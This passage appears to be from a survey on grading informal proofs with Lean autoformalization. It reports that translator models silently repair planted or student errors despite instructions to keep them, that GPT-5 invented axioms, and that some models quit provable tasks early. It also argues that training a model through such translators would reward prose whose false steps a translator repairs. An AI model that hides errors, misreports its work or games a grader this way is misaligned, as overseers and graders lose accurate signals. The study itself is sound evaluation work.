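#### The bound on the pressure

The second difference is larger. It occurs in a lemma which proves that two solutions of the equations with suitable properties must have the same velocity. Let w be the difference between the two velocities and π the difference between the two pressures. The proof looks at a region of radius about R and smoothly cuts off everything outside it. One quantity it has to control is an integral involving π and w near the edge of the region. The two versions bound the size of this integral by:

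- Paper, equation (10.19): (C/R) × [(B + 1)√B + R^(−3/4) B^(3/4)]
- Lean: C × [(√B + 1)(A/R + 1/R²) + R^(−7/4) B^(3/4)]

Here A measures the size of the derivatives of w inside the region, B measures the size of w itself, and C is a constant that doesn't depend on R. The final terms are the same once the 1/R is multiplied out, but the rest differs, and only the Lean bound contains A. The Lean result is stronger in one respect, because it holds at every time in the interval, while the paper's version holds at almost every time.

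The proofs also differ in method. Both recover the pressure from the velocity with Riesz transforms, which rescale the waves in a function according to their direction. The paper cites a known theorem to show that these transforms do not make a function too large, as measured by the integral of |f|^(3/2). The Lean proof moves the transforms to the other factor in the integral and measures size by the integral of |f|² instead, where the necessary bound follows easily from Fourier analysis. This approach requires a Sobolev inequality, which bounds a function by its derivatives and introduces A into the result.

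The translator may have chosen this route to avoid formalizing the theorem the paper cites. Lean has not checked whether the paper applies that theorem correctly, and a mistake in the paper's version of this step would not have affected the Lean proof.

Sobolev's inequality bounds B by a constant times A + 1, so both versions of the bound imply one of the form C(1 + A)^(3/2)/R. Either could therefore plausibly serve the same purpose in the larger argument. Bastounis and colleagues nonetheless call the two bounds hard to compare, because the paper gives an upper bound for B in terms of A but not the reverse.

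Bastounis and colleagues note in a footnote that the lemma's conclusion, w = 0, makes both sides of equation (10.19) equal to 0, so the paper's bound is trivially true. The paper can't use this shortcut, because it needs the bound to prove that w = 0. A reader who accepts the lemma because of a Lean proof can therefore be sure that (10.19) is true without knowing whether the paper derived it validly.

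#### What the comparison establishes

To find these differences, Bastounis and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to look for mistranslations in places they were concerned about, then compared the paper and the code by hand. They describe this as delicate and very time-consuming. They discuss only two places in detail, so the comparison does not show how much of the code departs from the paper. They also predict substantial mistranslations in OpenAI's companion proof about the Euler equations, based only on preliminary examinations.

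If a theorem was in doubt beforehand, a formal proof of it is some evidence that the written proof is correct, so their claim that it provides no such evidence is too strong. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 40% chance that the written proof is correct, a 30% chance that it is wrong but the theorem is true, and a 30% chance that the theorem is false. A Lean proof of the theorem rules out the last possibility, which raises the chance that the written proof is correct to 40/70, or 57%. Close agreement between the text and the code would raise it further, but would not guarantee that the written proof is correct.

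### Responses to the comparison

Reed (2026), in a news article for El-Balad.com, covered the dispute a month after OpenAI's announcement. The article contains no reply from OpenAI and leaves open whether the company would revise or defend the code. It quotes Hansen, who said "We are not saying that the natural-language proof is wrong" and added that both versions might well solve the problem. The headline's word "error" is therefore misleading. Reed concludes that mathematicians must read the machine-generated version line by line before trusting it. For the main theorem this is backwards, because the kernel has checked the Lean proof but not the reasoning in the paper. Mathematicians do still need to read the formal statement and its definitions.

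*From Dependency to Compositionality* (2026), a paper on turning language model output into typed logical expressions, discusses the same comparison. It notes that neither document contains the claim "this Lean code formalizes that paper", so checking either one alone can't confirm it. It favours a record that links each part of the formal version to the passage it came from. Such a record would have made the change in Lemma 8.6 much easier to find, although someone would still have to judge whether the linked passages meant the same thing.

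Other mathematicians have mostly talked about the theorem and how hard the paper is to read. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to get any human understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR, "The paper is not written for humans." A paper that few people can follow gets little of the scrutiny that normally catches mistakes, so readers are more tempted to rely on the Lean check even for the parts it did not cover.

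### When only the theorem matters

A natural objection is that a formal proof makes the written one unnecessary. If the paper and the Lean code differ, a mathematician can discard the paper and keep the code. The theorem is true because a valid proof exists, even if the written proof is worse.

A Lean proof can settle a conjecture without being compared with a written argument. Breitner recounts that when Levent Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, people rushed to check it with the verified kernel con-leche. If the Lean statement correctly expresses the hypothesis, a sound check that accepts the proof is enough to establish that the hypothesis is true.

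Accepting a formal proof that differs from the written one is often right for lemmas too. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, writes that he uses autoformalization to check quickly that a theorem is correct. He explains that a paper of over 100 pages on differential equations typically divides into five or six nearly independent parts that must fit together at the end. He and his collaborators use formal verification to establish "checkpoints", which let them take bigger risks elsewhere. The formal proof of a checkpoint doesn't have to follow the written argument, but it must prove the exact statement that the rest of the paper uses. If a later step needed the four-derivative bound from Lemma 8.6, a Lean proof of the five-derivative bound would not be a checkpoint for that step.

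The same condition applies when other people reuse a lemma. Lean's kernel checked the five-derivative bound in OpenAI's code, but someone who cites the paper's four-derivative bound may wrongly believe that Lean verified that too. The four-derivative bound is correct, but another unchecked bound might not be. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support large-scale formalization but warn that an effort done badly is more likely to do lasting damage than merely to waste resources.

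Mathematicians also reuse proofs, not only the statements they establish. Lee gives the example of a project led by Terence Tao that formalized a theorem about certain subsets of vector spaces with an upper bound of 2K¹². Someone later noticed that changing one constant in the argument from 1/9 to 1/8 improved the exponent from 12 to 11, and the existing formalization seems to have made the improvement fairly easy to formalize. Someone who knew only that the theorem was true could not have known which constant to change. Langley argues that in software verification the content of a proof is in theory irrelevant, but he makes an exception for proofs that engineers must adapt when the code changes.

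Bastounis and colleagues make a similar case about the Riemann hypothesis. Much of the interest in a proof comes from the hope that its ideas will work elsewhere, and few people will look for those ideas in millions of lines of Lean. They think it would be worse still if a mistranslated Lean proof led mathematicians to accept a wrong written proof and learn ideas that don't work.

The objection fails completely when the written proof is what needs a grade. A teacher who sets the cubic problem already knows that the inequality is true. The exercise tests whether the student can factor the polynomial and work out the signs of the factors, and the written proof gets both wrong. If the translator supplies the right factorization, the Lean proof doesn't show that the student can do either.

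Training a model to reason raises the same problem. If the model writes Lean directly, the kernel checks the proof that earns the reward. If the model writes prose and a separate translator produces the Lean, the wrong proof of the cubic inequality would receive the same reward as a correct one. Over many problems, this would reward the model for stating provable theorems and writing prose that a strong translator can work from. The model would have little reason to avoid false steps that the translator can repair.

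## Translators that silently correct errors

Researchers can measure how often translators repair false steps by inserting errors into correct mathematics and checking which ones survive translation. If a translator turns an invalid step or proof into a valid formal one, it has silently corrected the error. Tests that use only correct proofs can't detect this, because a translator that repairs every error can give the same results on them as one that copies everything.

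### Planting errors in correct steps

*FaithformBench* applies this idea to single steps. It uses the 1,179 of ProcessBench's 3,400 model-written solutions in which human experts found no errors. GPT-5.2 split these into steps and recorded which earlier steps each one depended on. Removing steps that only introduced something, such as "let x = 5", left 12,784 steps, from problems ranging from school arithmetic to olympiad questions.

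Next, GPT-5.2 rewrote each step to make it false but still plausible, for example by changing a sign or dropping a coefficient. On average, three models judged that 97.8% of these changes did make the step wrong. Four people labelled a sample of 219 changes and agreed with GPT-5.2's judgment on 95.9%. Leaving out the changes that the models judged ineffective moved no result by more than one percentage point.

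Each translator wrote Lean statements for the original and altered versions of every step, with `sorry` in place of a proof. A small prover, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 7B, then made two attempts to prove each statement or its negation. If the translator is faithful, the original step should be provable and the altered one refutable. The method needs no human-written translations because it relies only on knowing which version is valid.

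The developers calculate three rates:

- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of altered steps whose translation the prover proved. These are the silent corrections.
- The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of original steps whose translation the prover refuted. In these cases the translator introduced an error.
- The translation-failure rate (AFFR) is the share of all steps, original and altered, for which the translator produced no usable Lean statement.

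They combine these into a lower bound on how often the translator is unfaithful:

UFLB = ½ FPR + ½ FNR + AFFR.

The FPR and FNR each cover half of the steps, so the bound includes half of each. Suppose there are 1,000 original and 1,000 altered steps. The prover refutes 50 translations of original steps and proves 300 translations of altered ones, and the translator fails on 200 steps in total. Then the FPR is 30%, the FNR is 5%, the AFFR is 10%, and the bound is 15 + 2.5 + 10 = 27.5%. It is only a lower bound because it leaves out wrong translations that the prover can neither prove nor refute.

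### Specialized and general-purpose translators

The developers tested four small models trained to write Lean statements (Goedel, Kimina, StepFun and Herald) and four general-purpose ones (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen Plus and GPT-5.2). Newer models have since overtaken all eight.

Goedel was the best of the four specialized translators at preserving valid steps. It had the lowest false negative rate overall and was the only one to keep translation failures below 10% on the three harder datasets. But it also silently corrected the most errors, especially on those datasets. On the easiest dataset, all four had high false positive rates.

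Goedel still had the lowest UFLB of the four, because its low failure and false negative rates outweighed its silent corrections. Someone choosing a specialized translator by this combined score would pick the one that silently corrected the most errors. That might be acceptable for producing training data, but a grader needs to find errors.

The developers suspect that training causes this pattern. These models learn to produce Lean statements that a prover can prove, and repairing a false step is one way to do that. The way the false positive rate is calculated may also explain part of the pattern. The rate is a share of all altered steps, including those the translator failed to put into Lean, so a translator that fails often has fewer opportunities to correct errors.

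All four general-purpose models made fewer silent corrections than the specialized ones. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest UFLB scores and beat Goedel on every dataset. However, these models are much larger, and their prompt told them not to correct mathematical errors. The prompt also included an example of a false sum, 5000 + 4000 + 8000 = 14365, with a translation that kept the wrong total. The comparison can't separate the effect of the prompt from that of the models' size or training.

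As a check, the developers repeated the test on the specialized translators with cruder errors, made by a simple program that changed a number, swapped an operator or inserted "not". Goedel's false positive rate rose by 8.8 to 10.8 percentage points on the harder datasets, and the developers suggest that crude errors are easier for a strong model to notice and fix. The program also sometimes left a step true, as when it turned "17 is odd" into "13 is odd", but this probably does not explain the whole rise, because the other three translators' rates rose by at most 5 points on the same steps.

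### How a false step becomes provable

One of these cruder errors shows how little a translator has to change. The original step assumes that x is a real number with 3ˣ = 5 and concludes that 3ˣ⁺² = 9 × 5 = 45. The altered step says 51 instead. Kimina translated the altered step as follows, apart from the theorem's name:

```lean
theorem step (x : ℕ) (h : 3 ^ x = 5) :
    3 ^ (x + 2) = 51 := sorry
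```

The wrong number is still there, but x is now a natural number. Since 3¹ = 3 and 3² = 9, no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the theorem's hypothesis is never true and the prover can prove the theorem. Kimina correctly made x a real number when it translated the original step. If it had done the same here, the prover could have refuted the statement by taking x = log₃ 5, which makes the conclusion 45 = 51.

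Other translators removed errors in different ways:

- StepFun received the false claim that 2 × 54 = 118 and wrote 108 instead.
- Qwen Plus received a wrong factorization, 1/(n² + 5n + 4) = 1/((n + 2)(n + 3)), and made n a natural number. Lean rounds down when it divides natural numbers, so both sides became 0.
- GPT-5.2 received the claim that a line segment was 12 units long, when the right answer was 13. It left out the segment and wrote 12 = 12.
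- Claude Opus 4.7 received the claim that a customer's change equals the amount paid plus the total cost. It made this equation a premise as well as the conclusion.

Only StepFun corrected the mathematics in the usual sense. The others kept the false formula or number but changed what it meant or what the prover had to prove. Checking only that the writer's numbers appear in the Lean file would miss these cases.

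A system could catch the 3ˣ case by having the prover try to derive a contradiction from the premises alone. This would not catch the other four cases, and it would wrongly flag proofs by contradiction, whose premises are supposed to be inconsistent.

*FaithformBench* can't detect a change of meaning that leaves a true step true or a false step false. The paper notes that a translator could get a perfect score by turning every valid step into 0 = 0 and every invalid one into 0 = 1. More realistically, if GPT-5.2 had translated the original step in the line segment example as 13 = 13, the test would have counted it as a success.

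The results also depend on the prover. A small model with two attempts will fail to prove some silently corrected statements, so the measured rate of silent correction is a lower bound on the true rate. A stronger prover could raise this bound but not invalidate it.

### Errors inside whole proofs

In a whole proof, the theorem and the surrounding steps give a translator more clues about what a wrong step should have been. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, Gui, Yang and Shi (2026) made 2,637 small edits to problems from miniF2F and MATH-500 and asked seven models to translate the edited versions into Lean that compiles. Some edits changed one number or symbol, and others deleted the justification for a step but kept its conclusion.

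In one edited proof, "rewrite 4 as 2²" became "rewrite 4 as 5²". ProofBridge's Lean proof still contained 4 = 2². A model judge classified each output by whether it contained the edited value, the original value or neither. An author checked 150 of the judge's verdicts by hand, and two looked doubtful.

The table shows what happened on MATH-500 when the edit changed a number in the proof. The second column covers only outputs that contained one of the two values. Many others contained neither, often because an automatic tactic did the calculation without writing it out.

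| Translator | Kept the edited number | Compiled, original proofs | Compiled, edited proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.3% | 58.0% | 57.9% |
| ProofBridge | 41.4% | 33.2% | 33.9% |
| ProofFlow | 24.4% | 27.4% | 19.6% |

Gemini's Lean compiled about equally often whether or not the proof contained a changed number, so a grader would have learned almost nothing from a successful compile about whether the proof had been altered. ProofFlow's compile rate was lower for altered proofs, and its acceptance of a proof would have multiplied the odds that the proof was unedited by 27.4/19.6, or about 1.4. These figures are only a rough guide to grading, because some edits may have left the proof valid, and a file could compile with the wrong theorem or with `sorry` in it.

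The other four models were small provers that Gui and colleagues adapted for translation. Their compile rates fell by up to 12.9 points on MATH-500, but on miniF2F, three of the four had higher compile rates for edited proofs than for the originals.

Gemini 3.1 Pro did well on *FaithformBench*, where the prover refuted more of its translations of altered steps than any other model's. But the benchmark's prompt required it to keep errors and write only a statement, whereas Gui and colleagues asked for a proof that compiled. A request for a compiling proof also led GPT-6 Astra to repair the cubic proof in Bastounis and colleagues' example. The instructions and the task may therefore matter as much as the choice of model.

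Models reproduced edits to the theorem more often than edits to its proof. On miniF2F, ProofBridge kept 78.6% of the changed numbers in theorems but 39.4% of those in proofs. Gemini usually restored the original number even in the theorem, perhaps because it had memorized these well-known problems or inferred the correct number.

When Gui and colleagues deleted a justification from a miniF2F proof, the models also supplied one in 57.4% to 86.4% of the outputs that the judge could classify. The deleted text was reasoning stated explicitly in the original proof, such as a calculation or the use of a theorem. A grader that accepted the completed Lean proof would have given credit for reasoning missing from the informal proof.

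### Errors that students made

Planted errors may differ from the ones people make. Guo and colleagues provide evidence about students' own errors, using LeanSide, their proof-checking tool for undergraduates. Experts compared every step the students wrote with its Lean translation and found that LeanSide had unfaithfully translated 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect steps (19%).

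An incorrect step was therefore about eleven times as likely as a correct one to change meaning in translation. LeanSide translated 96.5% of all these steps faithfully, but that rate is high mainly because most of the steps were correct.

Twelve of the unfaithful translations were caused by a student's small mistake, such as leaving out a transpose, which swaps a matrix's rows and columns. Suppose A has three rows and two columns, and a student writes AA instead of AᵀA. The product AA does not exist because the dimensions don't fit. Lean includes a matrix's dimensions in its type, so it can't interpret a statement that contains `A * A`, and it rejects the file before anyone attempts a proof.

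Lean accepts the false claim that 4 divides k(k + 1) as a statement with `sorry` for its proof, so LeanSide could translate such a claim faithfully and then fail to prove it. A faithful translation of the formula with the missing transpose would not compile. LeanSide's compile-and-repair loop returned Lean's error message to the model, which corrected the student's formula until the statement compiled, although the prompt had told it to preserve the student's meaning even when it was wrong.

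The other main cause was vagueness. When a step was ambiguous, trivial or not really a mathematical claim, LeanSide sometimes turned it into a stronger claim than the student had intended.

### Keeping errors visible

The remedy with the clearest evidence is to settle a step's statement before the prover starts, so that the prover cannot change it. LeanSide does this, and it passed only one of the 95 incorrect steps that it translated faithfully. *FaithformBench* also does not count a proof if the prover altered the statement. But this remedy does not help if the translator has already removed the error, as in the 3ˣ example and the missing transposes.

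*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* tested whether separating translation from proving makes models more faithful. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 worked on 303 logic problems, writing the statement and proof either together or in two stages. When they wrote both together, 87% to 99% of the files compiled, and the paper found no sign that the models systematically distorted problems to make them provable. Separating the stages did not eliminate unfaithful translations. GPT-5 invented axioms during the proof stage, which could be detected by comparing the two stages. DeepSeek-R1 mistranslated premises in the first stage, and a model judge could not detect these errors.

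When Lean can't interpret a formula, a translator could report the problem to the writer instead of fixing it, as LeanSide sometimes did. One student had set a matrix equal to a number and dismissed an earlier error message. The message that "a matrix and a single number cannot be equal" made the student look again and find the mistake.

A repair loop that meets a false statement can also finish by proving the negation. The agents in *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* look for a counterexample when a proof search stalls. If they find one, they stop trying to prove the statement and send it for a review of what went wrong. The project also reverts a proved statement if it is found to be unfaithful, and counts a faithful statement as progress even if its proof is still `sorry`.

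Trying to prove a statement's negation can expose an error only if the error is still in the Lean statement. Kimina's version of the 3ˣ step is provable, so no prover can refute it. This method also can't reveal a missing justification if the unjustified claim is true.

Gui and colleagues and the developers of *FaithformBench* both propose training translators on invalid mathematics, but neither team tried it. Some indirect evidence suggests that training can help. Gui and colleagues used ProofBridge's released code to train a small prover, Kimina-Prover-RL-1.7B, to translate informal proofs into Lean, and they tested the prover before and after this training. On MATH-500, the original prover kept 5.2% of the changed numbers in proofs, while the resulting version of ProofBridge kept 41.4%. The training did not make it better at preserving gaps.

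Suitable training data exists. *LeanTutor* (2026) includes 146 deliberately incorrect proofs about basic arithmetic, and *FaithformBench* has thousands of altered steps. If the reward depended only on whether the prover refuted an altered step, a translator could earn it by writing 0 = 1 for every step that looked wrong. The reward would also have to depend on whether the Lean meant the same as the text.

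A grader could also limit the prover so that it can fill in routine details but not real gaps. LeanSide approximates this by using a fast, relatively weak model and warning about large jumps. When some students wrote a conclusion without a full argument, the warning showed them what was missing. However, a limited prover also fails on some correct steps, as LeanSide's false alarms showed.

Using a smaller model may not be enough to keep the prover from filling real gaps, because Lean's tactics are powerful. A single call to `nlinarith` can prove an inequality that a student was supposed to justify. The tactics and facts the prover can use may matter more than the model's size. In one LeanSide session, the prover justified a student's step with the conclusion of the whole proof, which made the argument circular. None of these studies varied the prover's strength to measure how many real gaps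 it would fill.

The last remedy is to require the translator to report every repair. The prompt in *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing* (2026) forbids quietly reinterpreting a claim and tells the model to flag anything it can't prove, because a "faithful sorry is worth more than a dishonest theorem". Such instructions are easy to add, but a similar one in LeanSide did not prevent the twelve repairs.

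A useful report would also identify where the repaired error came from. *FormaTheoria* (2026), a system for translating mathematical literature, distinguishes mistakes in the source's statements and proofs from mistakes made in translation. A grader should count a mistake in the written proof toward the grade but respond to a translation mistake only by translating again.

Writers can find some unreported repairs themselves if they can see what the system checked. In 11 of 87 revisions made with LeanSide, students discovered a mistake because the tool's English version of a step differed from what they had written. Their judgments matched the experts' on 83% of the unfaithful steps. Students missed an unfaithful translation in three cases, usually because LeanSide had marked the step green and they were focusing on steps with error messages.

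A grader who can't ask the writer could test the translator by changing one step of the submitted proof to something false and translating it again. If Lean accepted both versions, its acceptance of the original would be little evidence that the writer had got that step right. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (2026) describes a similar test for problems with numerical answers. If a problem has only one answer but Lean accepts proofs of two different ones, the formal statement must be wrong. Two model judges reviewed 225 statements flagged this way and agreed that 187 were unfaithful.

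## Correct proofs that fail to translate

A translator can fail on a correct informal proof, and if the grader marks the proof as failed for that reason, the result is a false rejection. A translator can also cause the opposite error by repairing false steps, which lets wrong proofs pass.

### How a failed translation becomes a failed grade

A problem at any stage, from writing the Lean statement to running the kernel, means there is no accepted file. A grader with only two verdicts must then give the same mark to a proof of a false theorem and to a correct proof whose translator misspelled a name.

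*LeanTutor*, a proof tutor for students, treats a student's proof as wrong if Lean reports an error, although its developers acknowledge that the translation may be at fault. Their spot checks suggested that mistranslation was not a big problem, but they left badly translated proofs out of their test of the whole system, so they have no error rate to report.

A better system records where each attempt stopped. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes five outcomes: Lean accepted a proof, Lean could interpret the statement but the prover did not prove it, Lean could not interpret the statement, the proof search timed out, or the translator produced no statement. Only the first outcome settles anything about the mathematics. Bourigault and colleagues use these categories to judge final answers, but they work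 equally well for proofs, and recording them takes almost no extra work because the system already has the information.

### How often correct proofs fail

In *AutoformBench*, Arnal, Rammal and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 341 tasks from 24 advanced sources, mostly university lecture notes. They chose theorems that Mathlib does not directly cover. Experts wrote the Lean statements and the definitions behind them, so each model only had to write the Lean proof. The models could read the informal proof in the source, search Mathlib, run Lean, revise their work, and spend up to $200 per task.

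| Model | Solved, out of 341 | Success rate | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 281 | 82.4% | 17.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 211 | 61.9% | 38.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 201 | 58.9% | 41.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 181 | 53.1% | 46.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 180 | 52.8% | 47.2% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 179 | 52.5% | 47.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 165 | 48.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 152 | 44.6% | 55.4% |
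| Claude Opus 4.8 | 150 | 44.0% | 56.0% |

If the source proofs are correct, using these runs to grade them would have made every failure in the table a false rejection. There is at least one partial exception. A formula in a textbook on submodular functions lacks two factors of ½, and the experts corrected it in the Lean statement. A grader that translated the printed formula faithfully would have been right to reject it.

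Failure rates in ordinary grading could be higher or lower than these. The theorems were hard to formalize by design, which raised the rates. But the experts' statements removed one source of failure, and the models could prove each theorem by any argument. A grader that had to follow the source's own argument would probably have failed more often. In one task about a property called local finiteness, Opus 5 followed the textbook's argument and stalled on two technical steps. In a run without the textbook, it finished by using a different argument that was easier to express in Lean.

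In a separate comparison, removing the textbook's informal proofs made little difference overall. Opus 5 solved 204 tasks with the proofs and 200 without them, and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 136 with them and 133 without. Success therefore depended far more on the theorem and the model than on the text, so a failure in such a system is weak evidence about how well the proof is written.

Other tests also show many failures on proofs that the test designers took to be correct. AIProver, from Jana and colleagues, failed on about a fifth of its test theorems even as a helper to Claude Code, and on more than a third as a helper to OpenAI's Codex. Low error rates per step also add up over a long proof. If LeanSide's 4% rate of false alarms on correct steps applied independently to each step, a correct 10-step proof would pass about 67% of the time, and a 20-step one about 45%.

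### Why correct proofs fail

The simplest cause is code that does not compile. To justify the claim that k(k + 1) is even, a translator can cite the Mathlib theorem `Int.even_mul_succ_self`. If it writes `Int.consecutive_even` instead, Lean reports an unknown identifier, although the mathematics is correct. A compile-and-repair loop usually fixes such mistakes. On the 230 AutoformBench tasks with a single missing proof, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 163 when it could use its tools and revise, but only 6 when it had to answer once without running Lean. A grader that relied on one such attempt per proof would therefore reject nearly every proof at this level of difficulty.

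A wrong type can turn a true step into a false one. Suppose that a writer adds one half and one half to get 1, and the translator writes:

```lean
theorem halves : 1 / 2 + 1 / 2 = 1 := sorry
```

Lean treats plain numerals as natural numbers unless something indicates otherwise, and division of natural numbers rounds down. A statement such as 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 therefore becomes 0 + 0 = 1, which a prover can refute. This kind of mistake is more likely when writers leave types unstated. Some students using LeanSide wrote a matrix factorization such as P = UΣV without giving the dimensions of U, Σ and V, which a human reader would infer. Guo and colleagues report that the tool could treat U, Σ and V as real numbers and then reject the step.

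A missing hypothesis has the same effect. One of the valid steps in *FaithformBench* concerns the three roots a, b and c of x³ + 3x − 1. Their sum is 0 and their product is 1, and it follows that a³ + b³ + c³ = 3abc = 3. The translator Herald kept only the fact about the product:

```lean
theorem cubes (a b c : ℂ) (h : a * b * c = 1) :
    a ^ 3 + b ^ 3 + c ^ 3 = 3 := sorry
```

The prover refuted this statement with a = 1, b = −1 and c = −1, whose product is 1 but whose cubes add up to −1.

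Such refutations were fairly rare in *FaithformBench*. Missing output was a bigger problem, especially for the specialized translators other than Goedel. Some of these failures had nothing to do with mathematics, because the benchmark recorded a failure whenever a specialized translator's prompt exceeded 4,000 characters.

A proof is harder still to translate when it relies on a definition or theorem that Mathlib lacks. Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues (2026), in *MathAdv*, collected 321 undergraduate and graduate problems in 13 fields, but postponed 23 of them because of gaps in the library. Their example is Riemannian geometry, the study of curved spaces, where Mathlib lacks some of the specialized definitions and supporting results such as the Bishop–Gromov inequality, which limits how fast the volume of a ball can grow with its radius. To translate a proof that merely cites this inequality,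 a translator must first build the theory behind it in Lean.

According to Arnal and colleagues, a model's success depends more on its ability to build missing theory than on the field of mathematics. Of GPT-6 Astra's 281 solutions, 93% used extra lemmas and 73% introduced new definitions, and this supporting material made up 94% of the code that the proofs relied on. The longer Astra's solution to a task was, the fewer of the nine models solved it (correlation −0.84). This evidence is indirect because it comes from the length of successful solutions rather than a diagnosis of each failure, and a theorem can need a long proof for other reasons.

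Even when every definition is available, a step that is obvious to a reader can be long in Lean. For example, 31 dominoes can't cover a chessboard with two opposite corners removed, because each domino covers one black and one white square and the missing corners have the same colour. Most readers accept this at once, but a translator has to define the board, dominoes, coverings and colours, and then prove that any covering would cover equal numbers of black and white squares. Yuan and colleagues found that models often identified a promising approach to a problem but could not turn it into a valid Lean proof.

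A prover can also stop too soon. The inequality a² + b² + c² ≥ ab + bc + ca holds because (a − b)² + (b − c)² + (c − a)² is never negative. A prover given these squares as a hint can finish quickly, but on a harder inequality of this kind, a prover without such a hint may reach its limit while trying other combinations. In AutoformBench, only 42 of the 1,369 failed runs used up their budget, and in the other 1,327 the model stopped before reaching that limit.

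Some of these models gave up on theorems they could prove. If a model reported failure before using 10% of its budget, the test software normally told it to continue. GPT-6 Astra then found 12 proofs in 13 such cases, Gemini 3.7 Flash found 41 in 199, and Opus 4.8 found none in 134. Results also depended on the effort setting. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 201 tasks at its headline setting but only 114 at medium effort, so a grader that counted each failure as a wrong proof would have rejected 87 more of the same proofs at medium effort.

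Finally, some arguments give the translator no explicit claim to translate. Suppose a writer proves |a − b| = max(a, b) − min(a, b) when a ≥ b and adds that the other case is similar. A reader can fill in that case by swapping a and b. In Lean, the translator must either write it out or use the tactic `wlog`, which requires a proof that the first case implies the general one. Pictures are harder to translate. A drawing of a square divided into L-shaped layers can convince a reader that the first n odd numbers add up to n², but a translator has to replace it with something like a proof by induction. None of the tests discussed here measures how often symmetry or pictures cause false rejections.

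### Telling the two kinds of failure apart

The most important safeguard is to mark a step wrong only if the prover refutes it. *FaithformBench* supports this rule, since the prover refuted few valid steps but left many unproved. The rule is not safe by itself, because the prover can refute a mistranslation such as `halves`.

A counterexample can help show whether the error is in the translation or the original proof, because the grader can test it against the original text. The values 1, −1 and −1 refute Herald's statement about cubes, but they are not the roots of x³ + 3x − 1, so the error is in the translation. In the flawed proof about odd numbers, k = 1 satisfies every assumption but contradicts the claim that 4 divides k(k + 1), so the error is in the original proof.

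Requiring a refutation costs a second proof search for every unproved step. It also misses gaps, so many wrong proofs would escape rejection.

After a long series of failed attempts, someone should also recheck the Lean statement. *AI4SLT* (2026), a project to formalize statistical learning theory, describes three false statements that survived several rounds of AI review. One used a rectangle as an upper bound for the area under a curve that was not monotone. Each time, the agent kept reporting `sorry` and proposing bigger changes to the proof until a person constructed a counterexample. *AI4SLT* recommends that people review every target statement before anyone tries to prove it, which is reliable but slow.

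If the system finds neither a proof nor a refutation, it can abstain. Bourigault and colleagues measured the effect of such abstentions on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. A model answered each question several times, and Lean tried to prove each distinct answer. When proved answers made up most of the sample, the most common proved answer was right 96% of the time. When they made up little of it, that answer was right only 20% of the time, and preferring it to the unproved answers was usually a mistake.

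Their system accepts an answer only if Lean has proved enough of the sample, and abstains otherwise. With the better of two translators, it accepted an answer on about 48% of the problems, was right on 98% of those, and abstained on the rest. Always taking the most common answer was right on 91% of all the problems. Bourigault and colleagues also prove that some abstention is unavoidable. If Lean has neither proved nor refuted an answer, nor shown it to be equivalent to a proved one, then Lean's results are consistent with that answer being either right or wrong.

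Retrying can reduce abstentions, but repeated runs of one model add little. Arnal and colleagues ran two models three times each on 72 tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 43 or 44 tasks per run and 45 across all three, and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 36 to 38 per run and 39 across all three. Adding a second translator helps more if the first is not the best available. Of the 341 tasks, Opus 5 solved 211 with the test's standard software, 218 with Claude Code, and 231 with at least one of the two. But adding all eight other models to GPT-6 Astra raised its total only from 281 to 282.

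Retries also cost money, especially on the proofs that need them most. The average failed run in AutoformBench cost about $57, twice as much as the average successful run. And each retry gives the system another chance to silently correct a wrong proof.

A system can find the first step it can't get through Lean and ask a person to check it, instead of retrying the whole proof. *FaithSieve* (2026) treats Lean's result as evidence about one step, and counts it as strong only if the system has picked out the right step and translated it faithfully. This approach requires a correct list of premises for every step, and the step it flags may just be the hardest one. But it leaves the person with much less to check. LeanSide's users recognized 99% of its inaccurate feedback. One student told Guo and colleagues that "it's much easier to decide if one step is correct" than to judge a whole proof.

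The grader can also ask the writer for more detail. *(Auto)formalization is supposed to be easy* (2026) argues that a rigorous written proof can always be expanded to any desired level of detail. If so, a writer who understands the proof should be able to break the difficult step into smaller ones. This takes the writer's time, and the expanded proof may include an argument that the student or model found only when asked for it, so the grader should keep the original and record what the writer added. More detail may not help every prover. Yuan and colleagues found that hints in prose improved the results of general-purpose models but could worsen those of models trained specially for Lean.

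When the obstacle is a published theorem, the translator can make it an explicit assumption. Suppose that a writer cites Fermat's Last Theorem to show that two positive fifth powers never add up to 7⁵:

```lean
theorem fifth_powers
    (flt : ∀ a b c n : ℕ, 0 < a → 0 < b → 0 < c → 2 < n →
      a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n)
    (a b : ℕ) (ha : 0 < a) (hb : 0 < b) :
    a ^ 5 + b ^ 5 ≠ 7 ^ 5 :=
  flt a b 7 5 ha hb (by norm_num) (by norm_num)
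```

The kernel checks that the conclusion follows from the cited theorem, which is all the writer claimed. The verdict is conditional, so someone has to confirm that the theorem is known and that the translator stated it correctly. If the translator had left out the condition that a, b and c are positive, `flt` would be false, and Lean could prove anything from it. This approach also fails when Mathlib lacks the definitions needed to state the theorem, as with some geometry problems in *MathAdv*.

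### Who bears the error

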